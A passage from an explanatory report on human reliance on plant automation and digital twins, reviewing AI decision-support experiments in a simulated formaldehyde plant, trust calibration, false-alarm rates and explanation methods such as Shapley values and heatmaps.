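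A fixed waiting period might achieve something similar with less work. Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier AutoCAMS experiment by Lorenz and others, in which the most automated aid waited a set time before acting so the participant could veto it. Those participants spent longer checking the diagnosis than people with a less automated aid, and did better when the aid failed completely. Approving quickly would not have let them finish sooner, so they had less reason to skip the check. Manzey and colleagues caution that the groups were under different time pressure and that practice affected the results. In a plant, the delay would have to be short enough not to cause harm when the twin was right.

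Regular manual operation addresses the other half of Bainbridge's problem, which is taking over from the automation. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. The AutoCAMS students who kept carrying out repairs kept improving at them, which supports the idea. But those experiments covered only hours of automation, so they can't show how much practice an operator needs after years of it.

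Manual operation can make the product less consistent, so a plant should choose a task where small errors do little damage and keep the emergency shutdown active. For example, the bioreactor operator could set the feed rate within the approved range for a few hours while the twin calculated its own rate without showing it. The operator would get practice from setting the rate and feedback from comparing it with the twin's afterwards.

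## AI advice during a plant upset

In the AutoCAMS experiments, the researchers decided in advance what the aid would recommend and when it would be wrong. The EU-funded Collaborative Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems project tested software that worked out its own advice from live readings in a simulated formaldehyde plant. Most of the people running the plant were chemical engineering students. Several papers on this experiment agree that the advice made people faster at handling the simpler faults, but disagree on whether it increased or reduced their awareness of what the plant was doing.

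The plant makes formaldehyde by reacting methanol with air. Nitrogen fills the space above the liquid in the methanol tank and keeps air out, because air and methanol vapor can form a flammable mixture. As a pump draws methanol from the tank, nitrogen must replace it. If the nitrogen flow stops, the pressure falls, and the tank can let in air or implode.

### How the software arrives at its advice

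*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) describes software that uses an influence diagram to identify the fault and recommend a range for the setting, and a reinforcement learning agent to pick a value within that range.

The diagram is a network of probabilities with decisions and utilities added (a utility is a number for how good or bad an outcome would be). The developers took most of the probabilities from physics rather than past data. For the tank, they used the ideal gas law,

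$$P=\frac{m\,R\,T}{M\,V},$$

where $m$ is the mass of nitrogen, $V$ the space it fills, $M$ its molar mass, $T$ the temperature and $R$ a constant. If no nitrogen comes in while the pump runs, $V$ grows and the pressure $P$ falls. The diagram treats 101,200 to 102,600 pascals as safe and anything below 96,800 as critical. The gas space therefore has to grow by only about 5% to take the pressure from the middle of the safe range to the critical level.

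To detect a fault, the software looks for readings that rarely occur together. It calculates

$$\text{conflict}=\ln\frac{P(e_1)\,P(e_2)}{P(e_1\text{ and }e_2)},$$

which is positive when two observations coincide less often than they would if they were unrelated. Suppose the nitrogen valve is in automatic mode 95% of the time, the flow is very low 3% of the time, and both are true 0.2% of the time. (These numbers are invented.) Then the conflict is $\ln(0.95\times0.03/0.002)\approx2.7$. The software next adds a possible fault to the list of observations. If the valve's controller is broken 0.1% of the time, and all three things are true 0.08% of the time, the result is $\ln(0.95\times0.03\times0.001/0.0008)\approx-3.3$. The conflict has disappeared, so the software reports a broken controller.

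It then compares the possible actions by their expected utility,

$$EU(a)=\sum_j U(a,h_j)\,P(h_j\mid\text{readings}),$$

where $h_j$ are the possible outcomes of action $a$. The developers put the cost of a tank explosion at about $1 million. If staying in automatic mode carried a 30% chance of a loss that size, its expected utility would be −$300,000. If switching to manual and raising the flow cut the chance to 0.1%, the figure would be −$1,000, and the software would recommend the switch. It repeats the calculation for each of the next ten minutes, so it can also warn of trouble ahead. In effect, the diagram is a digital twin of the tank, although the tank itself is simulated.

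For this fault, the diagram recommends manual mode and a nitrogen flow of 4–7 m³/h, compared with about 4 m³/h in normal running. The range is wide because finer divisions would make the probability tables too large to compute quickly. The reinforcement learning agent, a program that learned by trial and error, narrows the range to 5.6 m³/h. In training, it scored higher the closer it kept the process to its targets. Its learning method keeps two estimates of how well an action will turn out and uses the lower one, because a single estimate tends to be too high.

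The operator sees the agent's number only if it lies inside the diagram's range. Otherwise the screen shows just the range. This check would stop a recommendation of 12 m³/h, but it would let through 4.1 m³/h even if that were too little to restore the pressure. The check also depends on the diagram identifying the right fault. If a faulty meter showed a low flow when the real flow was normal, the diagram could wrongly identify the valve as the fault and recommend too much nitrogen, and 5.6 m³/h would pass the check.

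The experiment used two other faults. In the second scenario, the main nitrogen supply fails. The software first identifies the valve's controller as the cause. It checks the flow again after ten seconds and, because it is still too low, recommends the backup supply. The backup takes two minutes to start, so the software also advises slowing the pump.

The third scenario is much harder. A cooling fault sets off a flood of alarms, and the reactor may overheat. Nobody can repair the fault from the control room, so the software prompts the operator to call the supervisor, who sends someone into the plant. Until the 18th minute, the operator has to keep the reactor cool by adjusting its cooling water.

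Mietkiewicz and colleagues considered a model of the whole plant infeasible and built a smaller one specifically for the third scenario. The participants therefore received advice from software designed for the faults they faced. In a real plant, operators would face some faults that the software's designers had never considered.

### What each kind of support added

The experiment had 92 participants with an average age of 25, including a few doctoral students and professors. The researchers divided them into four groups of 23:

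- Group 1 had paper procedures and a list of alarms that were all the same color.
- Group 2 had the same procedures, but with alarms colored by priority.
- Group 3 had prioritized alarms and on-screen procedures.
- Group 4 had everything group 3 had, plus the AI advice.

All participants watched a five-minute video, trained for 30 to 45 minutes and then worked through the three scenarios in the same order. The hardest scenario came last, when people had the most practice but may have been tired. The fixed order complicates comparisons between scenarios but shouldn't bias comparisons between groups.

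In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) analyzed 87 of the participants and compared each group with the one before it. They ran about 30 statistical tests per comparison and counted a result as significant if a difference that large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. With that many tests, one or two per comparison would probably be significant even if the added support had no effect.

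Prioritizing the alarms seemed to help most in the hardest scenario. Group 2 failed significantly less often than group 1 (p = 0.034), and its members kept control of the reactor for longer (p = 0.002). For this scenario, Amazu and colleagues define "response time" as how long the operator kept the process going, so longer is better. But they discuss the second result as if it were a drawback, because their tables list it as a longer "response time".

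In *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024), moving the procedures from paper to a screen made little difference. Group 3, which had the on-screen procedures, responded faster in the easiest scenario, had fewer very good and very bad performances in the second, and acknowledged fewer alarms in the third. These three significant results, out of about 30, are not much more than chance would produce. The people with prioritized alarms and paper procedures even rated their procedures as slightly more helpful than the other groups did.

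Comparing groups 3 and 4 isolates the effects of the AI advice, which were much larger. In the first two scenarios, people with the advice switched to manual control and restored the pressure much sooner, and they had fewer alarms. These differences were too large to be explained by the number of tests. In the third scenario, the only significant difference was that people with the advice acknowledged more alarms.

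Mietkiewicz and colleagues report the times themselves, from a comparison of 23 people without the advice and 25 with it. These are almost certainly the participants in groups 3 and 4, despite the small difference in numbers, so the two papers do not confirm each other independently. The times come from 21 people in each group:

| Scenario | What the researchers timed | Without AI | With AI | Significant? |
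|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen control fails | Switching to manual | 276 s | 107 s | Yes |
| Nitrogen control fails | Setting the right flow | 339 s | 259 s | No |
| Nitrogen supply fails | Switching to manual | 267 s | 63 s | Yes |
| Nitrogen supply fails | Switching to the backup | 361 s | 155 s | Yes |
| Cooling fails | Switching to manual | 190 s | 117 s | No |
| Cooling fails | Keeping control of the reactor | 788 s | 680 s | No |

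Mietkiewicz and colleagues list the last row as a response time, which makes the AI group look faster. But if they used the same definition as the 2025 paper, the AI group lost control of the reactor almost two minutes sooner, although the difference was not significant.

The AI group was probably faster partly because it was warned earlier. The software could identify a fault before any alarm sounded, while the other group had to notice the fault or wait for the alarm. No group received the early warning without the advice, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain a better alarm alone would have provided.

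### Faster, but was it safer?

The advice did not significantly change how many people failed in any scenario. In the first, nearly everyone succeeded with or without it, so the three minutes it saved on switching to manual made no difference to the final result. In the second, outcomes were significantly less serious with the advice (p = 0.004), on a scale the researchers ranked from safe, through air getting into the tank, to shutdown and implosion. This is a real safety gain because someone can avoid outright failure and still let air into a methanol tank.

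For the hardest scenario, Amazu and colleagues estimated each group's chance of success with two statistical models. The models disagree about which support worked best:

| Model | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 22% | 52% | 36% | 31% |
| Logistic regression | 31% | 38% | 43% | 45% |

Prioritized alarms with paper procedures (group 2) come out best in the Bayesian network, while AI advice comes out best in the logistic regression. The results probably differ because the regression treats the group as a number from 1 to 4 with a single coefficient. With the other measurements held equal, its estimates can only rise or fall steadily from one group to the next, so it could not easily show group 2 doing best. The Bayesian network has no such restriction and is the better guide here.

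Amazu and colleagues conclude from the network's estimates that paper procedures may have advantages over more advanced support in very complex situations. The evidence is weak, because the differences in failures between groups 2 and 3 (p = 0.555) and between groups 3 and 4 (p = 0.176) were not significant. In a group of 21, the gap between 36% and 31% is about one person.

Why the advice helped so little in the third scenario is also unclear. The recommended cooling temperature changed with the state of the reactor, so people had to keep adjusting the setting during an alarm flood. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) found in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* that people whose settings were further from the agent's recommendations took longer to stabilize the process. The advice may have been good but hard to follow, or people who were struggling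 for other reasons may also have followed it less closely. Running the scenario with the agent in direct control would help distinguish these explanations.

The effect on workload was also smaller than the researchers suggest. People who received the advice reported less frustration (p = 0.02), but their overall workload score did not differ significantly (p = 0.21). Mietkiewicz and colleagues conclude that the software reduces workload, citing the lower frustration and a lower heart rate. They measured heart rate in only 31 people, and the difference was borderline (p = 0.05 in one test and 0.09 in another). Two of the researchers worked for Hugin Expert, which makes the software used to build the influence diagram.

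### Did the advice make people less aware?

The researchers measured situation awareness in two ways. After each scenario, participants filled in the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), a questionnaire on how well they thought they had followed events. None of its ten items differed significantly between people with and without the AI advice. The researchers also asked participants questions about the plant during the scenarios, using the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), and the AI group scored significantly lower.

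Mietkiewicz and colleagues interpret the lower score as a loss of awareness and suggest that people relied on the advice instead of working out the problem. Abbas and colleagues, who analyzed the same two groups, report lower awareness with the advice in their results and discussion but higher awareness in their abstract and conclusion. In the conclusion, they cite SART as evidence of the gain, even though they report that the AI group scored lower on that too. The abstract of the journal version, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2025), *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, still describes an increase.

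The AI group's lower SPAM score does mean less awareness, so Mietkiewicz and colleagues read the scale correctly. Amazu and colleagues reported in 2024 that the researchers in this experiment rated each spoken answer from 1 for very low awareness to 5 for high awareness. Researchers often use SPAM to time how quickly a person answers instead, on the theory that someone who understands the situation will know the answer or where to find it. A lower number is better on that scale, but this doesn't explain the AI group's result because the experiment used ratings.

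The comparison may not have been fair, because the two groups answered different questions. At the first point, people without the AI had to say which of two alarms to check first, and why, while people with it had to say what the decision support system was about. At the second point, the group without the AI explained why an alarm had gone off and what they planned to do, while the AI group explained what the software had suggested and whether it was clear. The timing also differed. According to *Experiment data* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024), most participants answered at about the 6th, 8th and 12th minutes, but the AI group answered right after specific actions.

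Only the last question, about what would now change in the plant and why, was the same for everyone. The AI group did significantly worse on this question too, which is the best evidence for a loss of awareness. An operator needs to know what will change, because someone who sets the nitrogen to 5.6 m³/h without expecting the pressure to rise would have no reason to worry if it kept falling.

The evidence still has weaknesses. The researchers who scored the answers must have known who had the AI, since they asked those people different questions, and this could have influenced their ratings. Someone questioned immediately after an action has also had less time to see its effect. The advice probably did reduce people's understanding of what they were doing, but it is uncertain by how much.

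Abbas and colleagues also found that, within the AI group, people who followed the agent's values more closely had higher SPAM scores. Two of the three questions for this group were about the advice itself, so people who paid attention to it would naturally score higher. The result therefore may not mean that following the advice improves awareness.

Eye-tracking showed that some people relied entirely on the advice, some looked only at the on-screen procedures, and others compared the two. Abbas and colleagues describe one participant who checked the advice against the procedures and one who mostly followed it. The one who checked took longer to recover, faced more alarms and had worse outcomes. A comparison of two people proves little, but it illustrates how checking can delay recovery when the advice is right. Mietkiewicz and colleagues recommend using the software when time is short and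 the ordinary procedures when it isn't. This seems sensible, but they did not test whether people can switch between the two this way.

### Predicting which operators will fail

The researchers also tried to predict failure from the plant's logs. If software detected that an operator was losing control, it could alert a supervisor or offer to take over. Logs are more practical than eye-trackers and heart monitors because plants already record them and operators don't have to wear anything.

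Amazu and colleagues' Bayesian network correctly classified 89.5% of runs as successes or failures, and their logistic regression 86%. The researchers tested the network on runs they had left out of its training, repeating the process with 1,000 random divisions of the data. However, about 72% of the runs in the test sets were successes, so always predicting success would have been equally accurate. Based on the network's own estimates, predicting success in the first two scenarios and failure in the third would be right about 82% of the time. The rest of the logged data therefore improved accuracy by only about 7 or 8 percentage points over knowing the scenario. The network also missed about five of the 23 failures in an average test set.

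More importantly, the network used totals from the whole run, such as the number of alarms. A failing plant sets off more alarms, so these totals are partly a result of the failure. In the third scenario, the "response time" given to the model was how long the person had kept control, which nearly reveals the outcome. A model like this can classify finished runs, but a supervisor needs a warning while there is still time to help.

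The AI advice shortened the time people took to first switch to manual, which was a clearer improvement than almost any other in the study. But this time did not help either model predict failure, so switching sooner apparently did not distinguish people who succeeded from those who failed. In the regression, opening more of the plant's displays was associated with fewer failures. People may succeed partly because they look around more, or people who understand the plant may know which displays to open.

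Abbas and colleagues report a higher accuracy of 95.8% in predicting failure in the third scenario. They used a hidden Markov model, which treats a process as moving between states that can't be observed directly and infers those states from a series of readings. Their model had three states, and they interpreted one as impending failure. Unlike the network, it processed the logs as a sequence over time, so it could in principle give a warning before the scenario ended.

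The 95.8% would correspond to 46 correct predictions for the 48 people in the two groups. Abbas and colleagues do not describe testing the model on people whose data was not used to fit it. A model with many adjustable parameters can fit 48 people very well and do much worse on anyone else. Roughly two-thirds of people failed this scenario, so always predicting failure would have scored about 66%. The researchers also say the model predicted failures well in advance, and show examples, but they do not report how many minutes of warning it typically gave. The response to the overheating reactor described earlier took 16 minutes, so a warning two minutes before the failure would have been useless there.

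Abbas and colleagues suggest that when the model predicts a failure, the software could ask the operator for permission to take over. This keeps the decision with a person, but it adds another decision when they are least able to think about it. An operator who is losing track of the plant will also struggle to judge whether the software understands it any better.

### What students can tell us about experienced crews

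The participants knew chemistry and had some sense of how a plant works, but few had worked in a control room. Each had less than an hour of training beforehand and worked mostly alone. Each run lasted 15 to 18 minutes, and the fault appeared after one minute. By contrast, an experienced crew knows its own plant, shares the work and may go months without a serious upset.

These differences probably exaggerate the benefit of the advice. A student who doesn't know what to do about a low nitrogen flow gains a lot from a box that gives the answer, while an experienced operator might have switched to manual within a minute anyway. The experiment is better evidence about new operators, and Abbas and colleagues suggest using the software to train them. But if the loss of awareness is real, trainees are also the people who most need to work out what their actions do.

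The loss of awareness could be smaller or larger for experienced crews. They may already understand the process well enough to predict the effect of a recommended setting, but they would also use the software for years, which gives complacency much longer to develop. Three short runs with software built for those faults could not show how a crew would react the first time the software recommended the wrong flow.

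The students' results are most useful for finding problems that experienced operators would probably have too. For example, the advice made little difference when alarms flooded in and the recommended setting kept changing. An experienced crew would probably handle the alarms better, but they would still have to read each new setting, decide whether to trust it and enter it before the next one appeared.

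## Trust, distrust and explanations

An operator can err by following a digital twin's bad recommended setting or by rejecting a good one. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, called relying on automation too much "misuse" and relying on it too little "disuse". Complacency and automation bias are forms of misuse. Disuse may include ignoring the twin's alarms, or setting the feed by hand because the twin was wrong last month.

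They used a third term, "abuse", for designers and managers who automate a task without considering the effect on the people who work with it. The operator then gets whatever work is left over. Suppose a company automates the feed and leaves the operator to answer the twin's alarms, most of which are false. The operator will probably start ignoring them, and a supervisor might see only this disuse and not the management decision that led to it.

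### Calibrated trust

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that something will help you reach your goals when you are uncertain and have something to lose. Reliance is a behavior, and it does not always match trust. An operator may trust the twin but be too busy to turn it on, or distrust it but follow it because a supervisor insists. A questionnaire about trust therefore can't establish whether an operator will rely on the twin.

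Trust is calibrated when it matches how well the system performs. Lee and See give examples of too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship ran aground. Operators at some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

An operator's trust can match a twin's average accuracy and still be wrong in every situation. Suppose a twin's recommendations are right 95% of the time in steady running but only 60% of the time during start-up, and one recommendation in seven comes during start-up. Overall, the twin is right 90% of the time. An operator who gives every recommendation a 90% chance of being right accepts too much during start-up and double-checks too much the rest of the time. Lee and See use the term "resolution" for how well trust reflects such differences in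 reliability. A plant could improve it by showing operators the twin's record for start-up and steady running separately.

### Switching off model predictive control

Model predictive control is the best-known case of disuse in process plants. Shahab and colleagues report that operators sometimes disable it because they don't understand or trust its adjustments. Many operators are used to simple controllers that each adjust one setting to keep one reading on target. If glucose is low, a simple controller adds feed. A model predictive controller might cut the feed instead, because the recipe will cool the culture at midnight and the cells will then eat less. An operator who can't see the forecast could easily mistake this for a fault.

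Howard Boder's *Switching off*, an article for chemical engineers, is about why operators do this and how to prevent it. Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues (2015) argue in *Model Predictive Control in Industry* that many industries need easier-to-use controllers more than better algorithms.

Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* cites two older surveys in which advanced controllers ran 86% and 77% of the time, so they were off for about 51 and 84 days a year. Distrust explains only part of this, since engineers also stop controllers for maintenance or because the model no longer fits the plant. The figures can also understate disuse, because a controller still counts as running when operators have narrowed its limits so far that it can hardly move anything.

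Brian Ashcraft, an engineer at Dow, said in Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control* that an operator who sees something inexplicable is obligated to turn the controller off, because the operator's job is to keep the plant safe and running. This rule is reasonable when the process is heading for a dangerous limit, but it is too broad as a general rule. It would forbid any good move that the operator would not have thought of, and companies buy these controllers partly for such moves.

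Running the process by hand also has risks. The trade magazine Control Global reports that some people noticed their staff had become less skilled at running complex equipment, such as a refinery's crude oil tower, with the controller offline.

Suppose the controller earns $2,000 more per shift than manual operation, and a batch is worth $1 million. If an operator working by hand has a 0.1% chance of spoiling the batch during the shift, switching off costs

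$$\$2{,}000+0.001\times\$1{,}000{,}000=\$3{,}000.$$

Switching off the controller is worthwhile if its chance of spoiling the batch is above 0.3%, so even weak evidence of a fault can justify it. But if the operator is out of practice and would spoil the batch 2% of the time, the controller's risk has to exceed 2.2%.

An operator would have been right to take control of the feed from an automatic twin on the night of the faulty pump, because the twin was calculating from a false counter reading. Leaving the feed in manual for weeks after the pump was replaced would have been disuse. Oil & Gas Journal describes controllers that plants shut off and recommission several times, and some that they abandon altogether. The operator should record the reason for switching off, and a named engineer should be responsible for fixing the problem or explaining the twin's move.

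### How false alarms destroy trust

False alarms are a common cause of disuse. According to Parasuraman and Riley, they often occur because designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the fault is.

Suppose a fault is present in one of every 1,000 checks. A detector catches 99% of faults and gives a false alarm in 1% of the checks where nothing is wrong. In 100,000 checks there are 100 faults, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also gives 999 false alarms in the other 99,900 checks. The chance that an alarm is real is

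$$P(\text{fault}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{99}{99+999}\approx0.09,$$

or about one in 11. If the detector checks once an hour, the operator gets a real alarm about every six weeks, with ten false ones in between. The engineer can truthfully describe the detector as 99% accurate, and the operator can truthfully complain that it is nearly always wrong.

When this detector raises no alarm, though, it is almost always right. It misses one fault in about 99,000 such checks. An operator with well-calibrated trust would be skeptical of its alarms but rarely need to worry without one.

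Making the detector less sensitive could help. If it caught only 90% of faults but gave false alarms in 0.1% of healthy checks, nearly half of its alarms would be real. But it would miss 10 faults in 100 instead of 1, which may be unacceptable if the fault can destroy a reactor.

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) tested how people respond to unreliable alarms. Students in a simulated chemical control room ordered supplies while an alarm system inspected containers of the finished product. The researchers varied how many containers were bad, so that the share of real alarms ranged from 10% to 90%.

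In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check an alarm. When 10% of alarms were real, the students eventually responded to only about 16% of alarms. When 70% or more were real, they responded to almost all. Of the 35 students for whom at most half of the alarms were real, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms.

Ignoring the alarms was a rational way to score points, because the experiment penalized missing a bad container and needlessly reworking a good one equally. In plants, the two errors rarely cost the same. With the detector whose alarms were correct one time in 11, responding to every alarm is worthwhile if a missed fault costs more than about ten times as much as a wasted response.

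In the second experiment, another 80 students could check each alarm against data that were always correct, but checking took about eight seconds and kept them from their other task. They checked nearly all the alarms even when 90% were false, and hardly anyone ignored them. Students in the group with 90% false alarms made the right decision for 98% of alarms, compared with 87% in the group where 90% of alarms were real and students more often responded without checking. A third experiment lengthened the check to about 14 seconds, and most students still did it. A fourth added another task, which did affect how students responded.

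Checking reduced the number of supply orders the students completed. Where at most half of the alarms were real, they completed about 61, compared with 75 in the first experiment. They had a perfect source of information, which operators rarely do, and they worked for less than an hour. Even so, the results suggest that a plant can keep operators responding to a mediocre alarm if it gives them a quick way to check it. At the bioreactor, an alarm about the feed could come with the feed tank's weight and the pump's count.

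### What Shapley values can explain

To check an alarm, an operator has to know which readings to look at. Some software identifies them by calculating how much each reading contributed to a fault score. A common method uses Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a team's winnings among its members. Shahab and colleagues describe how Bhakte and others used Shapley values to explain the output of a neural network that classifies faults.

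Suppose a detector's fault score is 0.1 when every reading is normal and 0.9 tonight. Only lactate and alkali use are unusual. The software recalculates the score with one or both of them at tonight's value:

| Readings at tonight's values | Fault score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| Lactate only | 0.3 |
| Alkali use only | 0.2 |
| Both | 0.9 |

Adding lactate first raises the score by 0.2, and adding it second raises it by 0.7. Its Shapley value is the average over the two orders:

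$$\phi_{\text{lactate}}=\frac{(0.3-0.1)+(0.9-0.2)}{2}=0.45.$$

For alkali use,

$$\phi_{\text{alkali}}=\frac{(0.2-0.1)+(0.9-0.3)}{2}=0.35.$$

The two values add up to 0.8, which is the whole rise in the score. With more readings, the software averages over every possible order. Twenty readings have more than a million combinations, so the software usually estimates the values from a sample.

The calculation is correct, but the operator can't tell from it what to do. High lactate and high alkali use fit overfeeding, but they also fit a lack of oxygen, which needs a different remedy. If the cause is the faulty pump, its counter gets a Shapley value of zero, because the counter's reading is normal. Shapley values explain why the detector gave a high score, but the cause of the fault may not show up in the detector's data.

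*Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (2023) argues that the value of a maintenance system depends much less on how accurate its alarms are than on whether operators respond with relevant action. Planning a repair involves several people and competing priorities, which a list of each reading's contribution to the alarm leaves out. A more useful explanation for the bioreactor would list overfeeding, low oxygen and a pump fault as causes that all fit the readings, and the feed scale and second oxygen probe as ways to tell them apart.

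### Trusting more and deciding better

Researchers often test explanations by asking people whether they trust the system more. Higher trust is an improvement only if people trusted the system too little before.

In a 2023 experiment on predictive maintenance, Gentile, Donmez and Jamieson gave some participants no explanation of the system's choice, told some why it had made the choice, and told some both why it had made the choice and why it had not chosen something else. Shahab and colleagues report that explanations significantly reduced decision times and increased trust, which they take as confirmation that people follow automated suggestions more confidently when they understand the reasons. But people would also decide faster and trust the system more if the explanations had led them to stop checking its choices, so these results do not show that they made better decisions.

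Shahab and colleagues also describe a 2024 thesis by Pedraza on diagnosing sensor failures, overheating and short circuits in lithium-ion batteries. Operators did not come to trust the model even with explanations, because they often noticed that its predictions did not match the battery's actual state. Shahab and colleagues suggest that the operators may not have known the model's limitations and might have come to trust it with more time. But if the predictions were wrong, the operators were right to trust the model less, and the explanations may have helped them notice the errors.

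To test whether explanations help people reject wrong advice, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, counted how often 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland did so. The workers had almost 14 years of experience on average. Each inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective, shown next to a picture of a faultless board. An AI gave every board a quality score from 0 to 100. Everyone had the same images, scores and time limit, but one randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap that colored the places where the AI had detected a possible defect.

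The researchers ran a similar experiment with 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the success rates on healthy and defective cases, so people cannot score well by approving everything.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
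| Followed correct advice | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Overruled wrong advice | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |

The heatmaps clearly improved the factory workers' decisions without slowing them down, at about five seconds per board. Without heatmaps, the workers did worse than the AI would have done alone (95.6%), mainly because they overruled it when it was right. The heatmap explanations nearly eliminated this problem, known as disuse.

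There is less evidence on how the heatmaps affected workers' responses to wrong advice, because the AI was wrong on only five of the 200 boards, judging by its accuracy figures. On average, the heatmaps helped each worker catch about half an extra AI error and avoid about ten mistaken rejections of correct advice, so roughly 95% of the improvement came from workers trusting good advice.

In Senoner and colleagues' second experiment, radiologists with heatmaps overruled wrong AI advice less often than those without. The AI was wrong on only five images, so the difference may be due to chance. Still, Senoner and colleagues attribute the overall benefit of heatmaps partly to people overruling wrong advice more often, which this experiment does not support.

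The radiologists made better decisions overall because the AI was right on 90% of the X-rays. Explanations raised the share of correct advice they followed by 9.7 percentage points and lowered the share of wrong advice they overruled by 6.9. If following wrong advice costs $k$ times as much as rejecting correct advice, the explanations do more good than harm only if

$$0.9\times9.7>0.1\times6.9\times k,$$

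which means that $k$ must be less than about 13. For a twin that schedules cleaning, it probably is. For a twin that controls the cooling of a reactor that could run away, one wrong recommendation could easily cost more than 13 needless rejections, and the same kind of explanation would make the plant less safe.

The factory workers may have handled wrong advice better because they could check the heatmap at a glance. If it highlighted a component that matched the reference picture, the AI was probably wrong. The radiologists had no such reference, and highlighting a shadow may have made it look more like a lesion. Operators of a digital twin are often more like the radiologists, since they can't tell by looking at a cell culture whether it is overfed. They need explanations that refer to something they can check outside the twin.

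In experiments in Zelun Tony Zhang's thesis, people without specialist knowledge relied too much on AI recommendations, particularly for hard decisions and after repeated use. Explanations of which features had influenced the AI did not effectively reduce this overreliance. Senoner and colleagues mention an earlier study in which explanations improved accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points. Its participants had also seen deliberately biased explanations, which may have made them trust the genuine ones less.

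Explaining why the system rejected the person's likely answer may be more useful. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested this with 628 people in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. These explanations improved people's ability to make decisions on their own, without making their decisions with the AI less accurate. For example, if operators tend to blame high lactate on overfeeding, a twin that detects low oxygen could show which reading rules out overfeeding. An operator who learns this has a better chance of noticing when the twin is wrong.

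### Language models that explain themselves

Ashcraft complained in Chemical Processing that AI advisers often cannot explain how they reached their conclusions, so operators and engineers abandon them. Software companies can now add a language model that will produce an explanation for almost any recommendation. These explanations may reduce disuse, but they could increase misuse if they sound just as convincing when the recommendation is wrong.

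Direct evidence from plants is scarce. Suppliers already sell AI advisers for process control, but no published trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how often plant operators catch a language-model assistant's wrong explanations. The formaldehyde experiments are only indirectly relevant because they tested advice from an influence diagram and a reinforcement learning agent rather than a language model.

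An explanation is evidence for a recommendation only to the extent that it would have looked different if the recommendation were wrong. It can add very little evidence, just like approval from an operator who accepts nearly everything. Suppose nine in ten recommendations are right, and an operator finds the explanation convincing for 95% of the right ones and 90% of the wrong ones. A convincing explanation then raises the chance that the recommendation is right from 90% to only 90.5%. If the operator feels much more confident after reading it, the explanation has made their trust less calibrated.

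A fluent explanation can cite a reading that doesn't exist or draw the wrong conclusion from real readings, and the two errors need different checks. For example, the assistant might cite a reading from a second oxygen probe that agrees with the first, in a tank that has only one. The operator can catch this if every reading in the explanation links to the instrument and the time of measurement. But on the night of the faulty pump, an assistant could have quoted every reading correctly, including the pump's false count, and still wrongly concluded that the cells were producing too much lactate from a normal feed. The links would not have exposed that error.

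One possible remedy for over-reliance is to have the model write one explanation supporting a claim and another refuting it. Microsoft's *Contrastive explanations*, a guide for software designers, illustrates this with a method by Si and others that uses ChatGPT. In the guide's example, the claim is true and the explanation refuting it contains factual errors. Seeing both explanations can remind people that the model can generate arguments for something false. Microsoft warns that attempts to reduce over-reliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with the system's actual users.

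Two persuasive paragraphs could also confuse an operator more than one, especially during an alarm. They would be most useful if the assistant had to name a reading that would differ between the two explanations. For example, the feed tank should have lost as much weight as the pump's counter indicates if the cells are at fault, and more if the pump is at fault. The operator can then check the scale instead of choosing the more persuasive paragraph.

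## What the operator sees: screens and alarms

The operator has to find the readings from the feed scale and the pump's counter before comparing them. If they are three menus apart, a busy operator may press "accept" without looking. Engineers call a plant's screens, alarms and controls its human-machine interface (HMI). A twin adds information to the HMI, much of it calculated.

### Estimates that look like measurements

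An ordinary control-room screen mostly shows instrument readings. A twin adds forecasts, recommended actions and estimates of things no instrument measures. Shahab and colleagues write that trends and predictive displays help operators see problems coming and act early. Palmer and colleagues cite a list by Jones and others of what a human-machine interface should do. The list includes showing what can happen next and how the system as a whole is developing, both of which are hard to see from raw readings.

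A calculated number looks just like a measured one on the screen. The bioreactor's screen might show a temperature of 36.8 °C next to a count of 20.0 billion living cells per liter. A probe measures the temperature, but the cell count comes from the oxygen calculation described earlier, which gave a result 25% too high once the cells began using more oxygen.

An engineer can mark an estimate with a symbol, give it fewer digits, and add the age of the last independent check, as in "≈20 (17–23), last counted 12 hours ago". A bright color would be a bad choice for the mark, because Shahab and colleagues advise reserving bright red and yellow for alarms. They also advise keeping wording, color, size and position consistent across the interface. If the twin rejects a reading as an outlier, the screen should show the reading crossed out instead of removing it, because the operator may have reason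 to think the reading was right.

### Showing how uncertain a forecast is

Suppose the twin forecasts 2.0 grams of lactate per liter for this time tomorrow, and the cells start to suffer at 2.5. A single line on the trend would look safe. But the current estimate has a typical error of 0.17, and each hour of forecasting might add an independent error of 0.1. After $h$ hours, the typical error is

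$$\sqrt{0.17^2+h\times0.1^2},$$

which comes to 0.30 after six hours and 0.52 after 24. If the errors follow a bell curve, the 90% band for tomorrow runs from about 1.15 to 2.85, and lactate has about a one in six chance of passing 2.5. A shaded band around the line would let the operator see that the limit is within reach.

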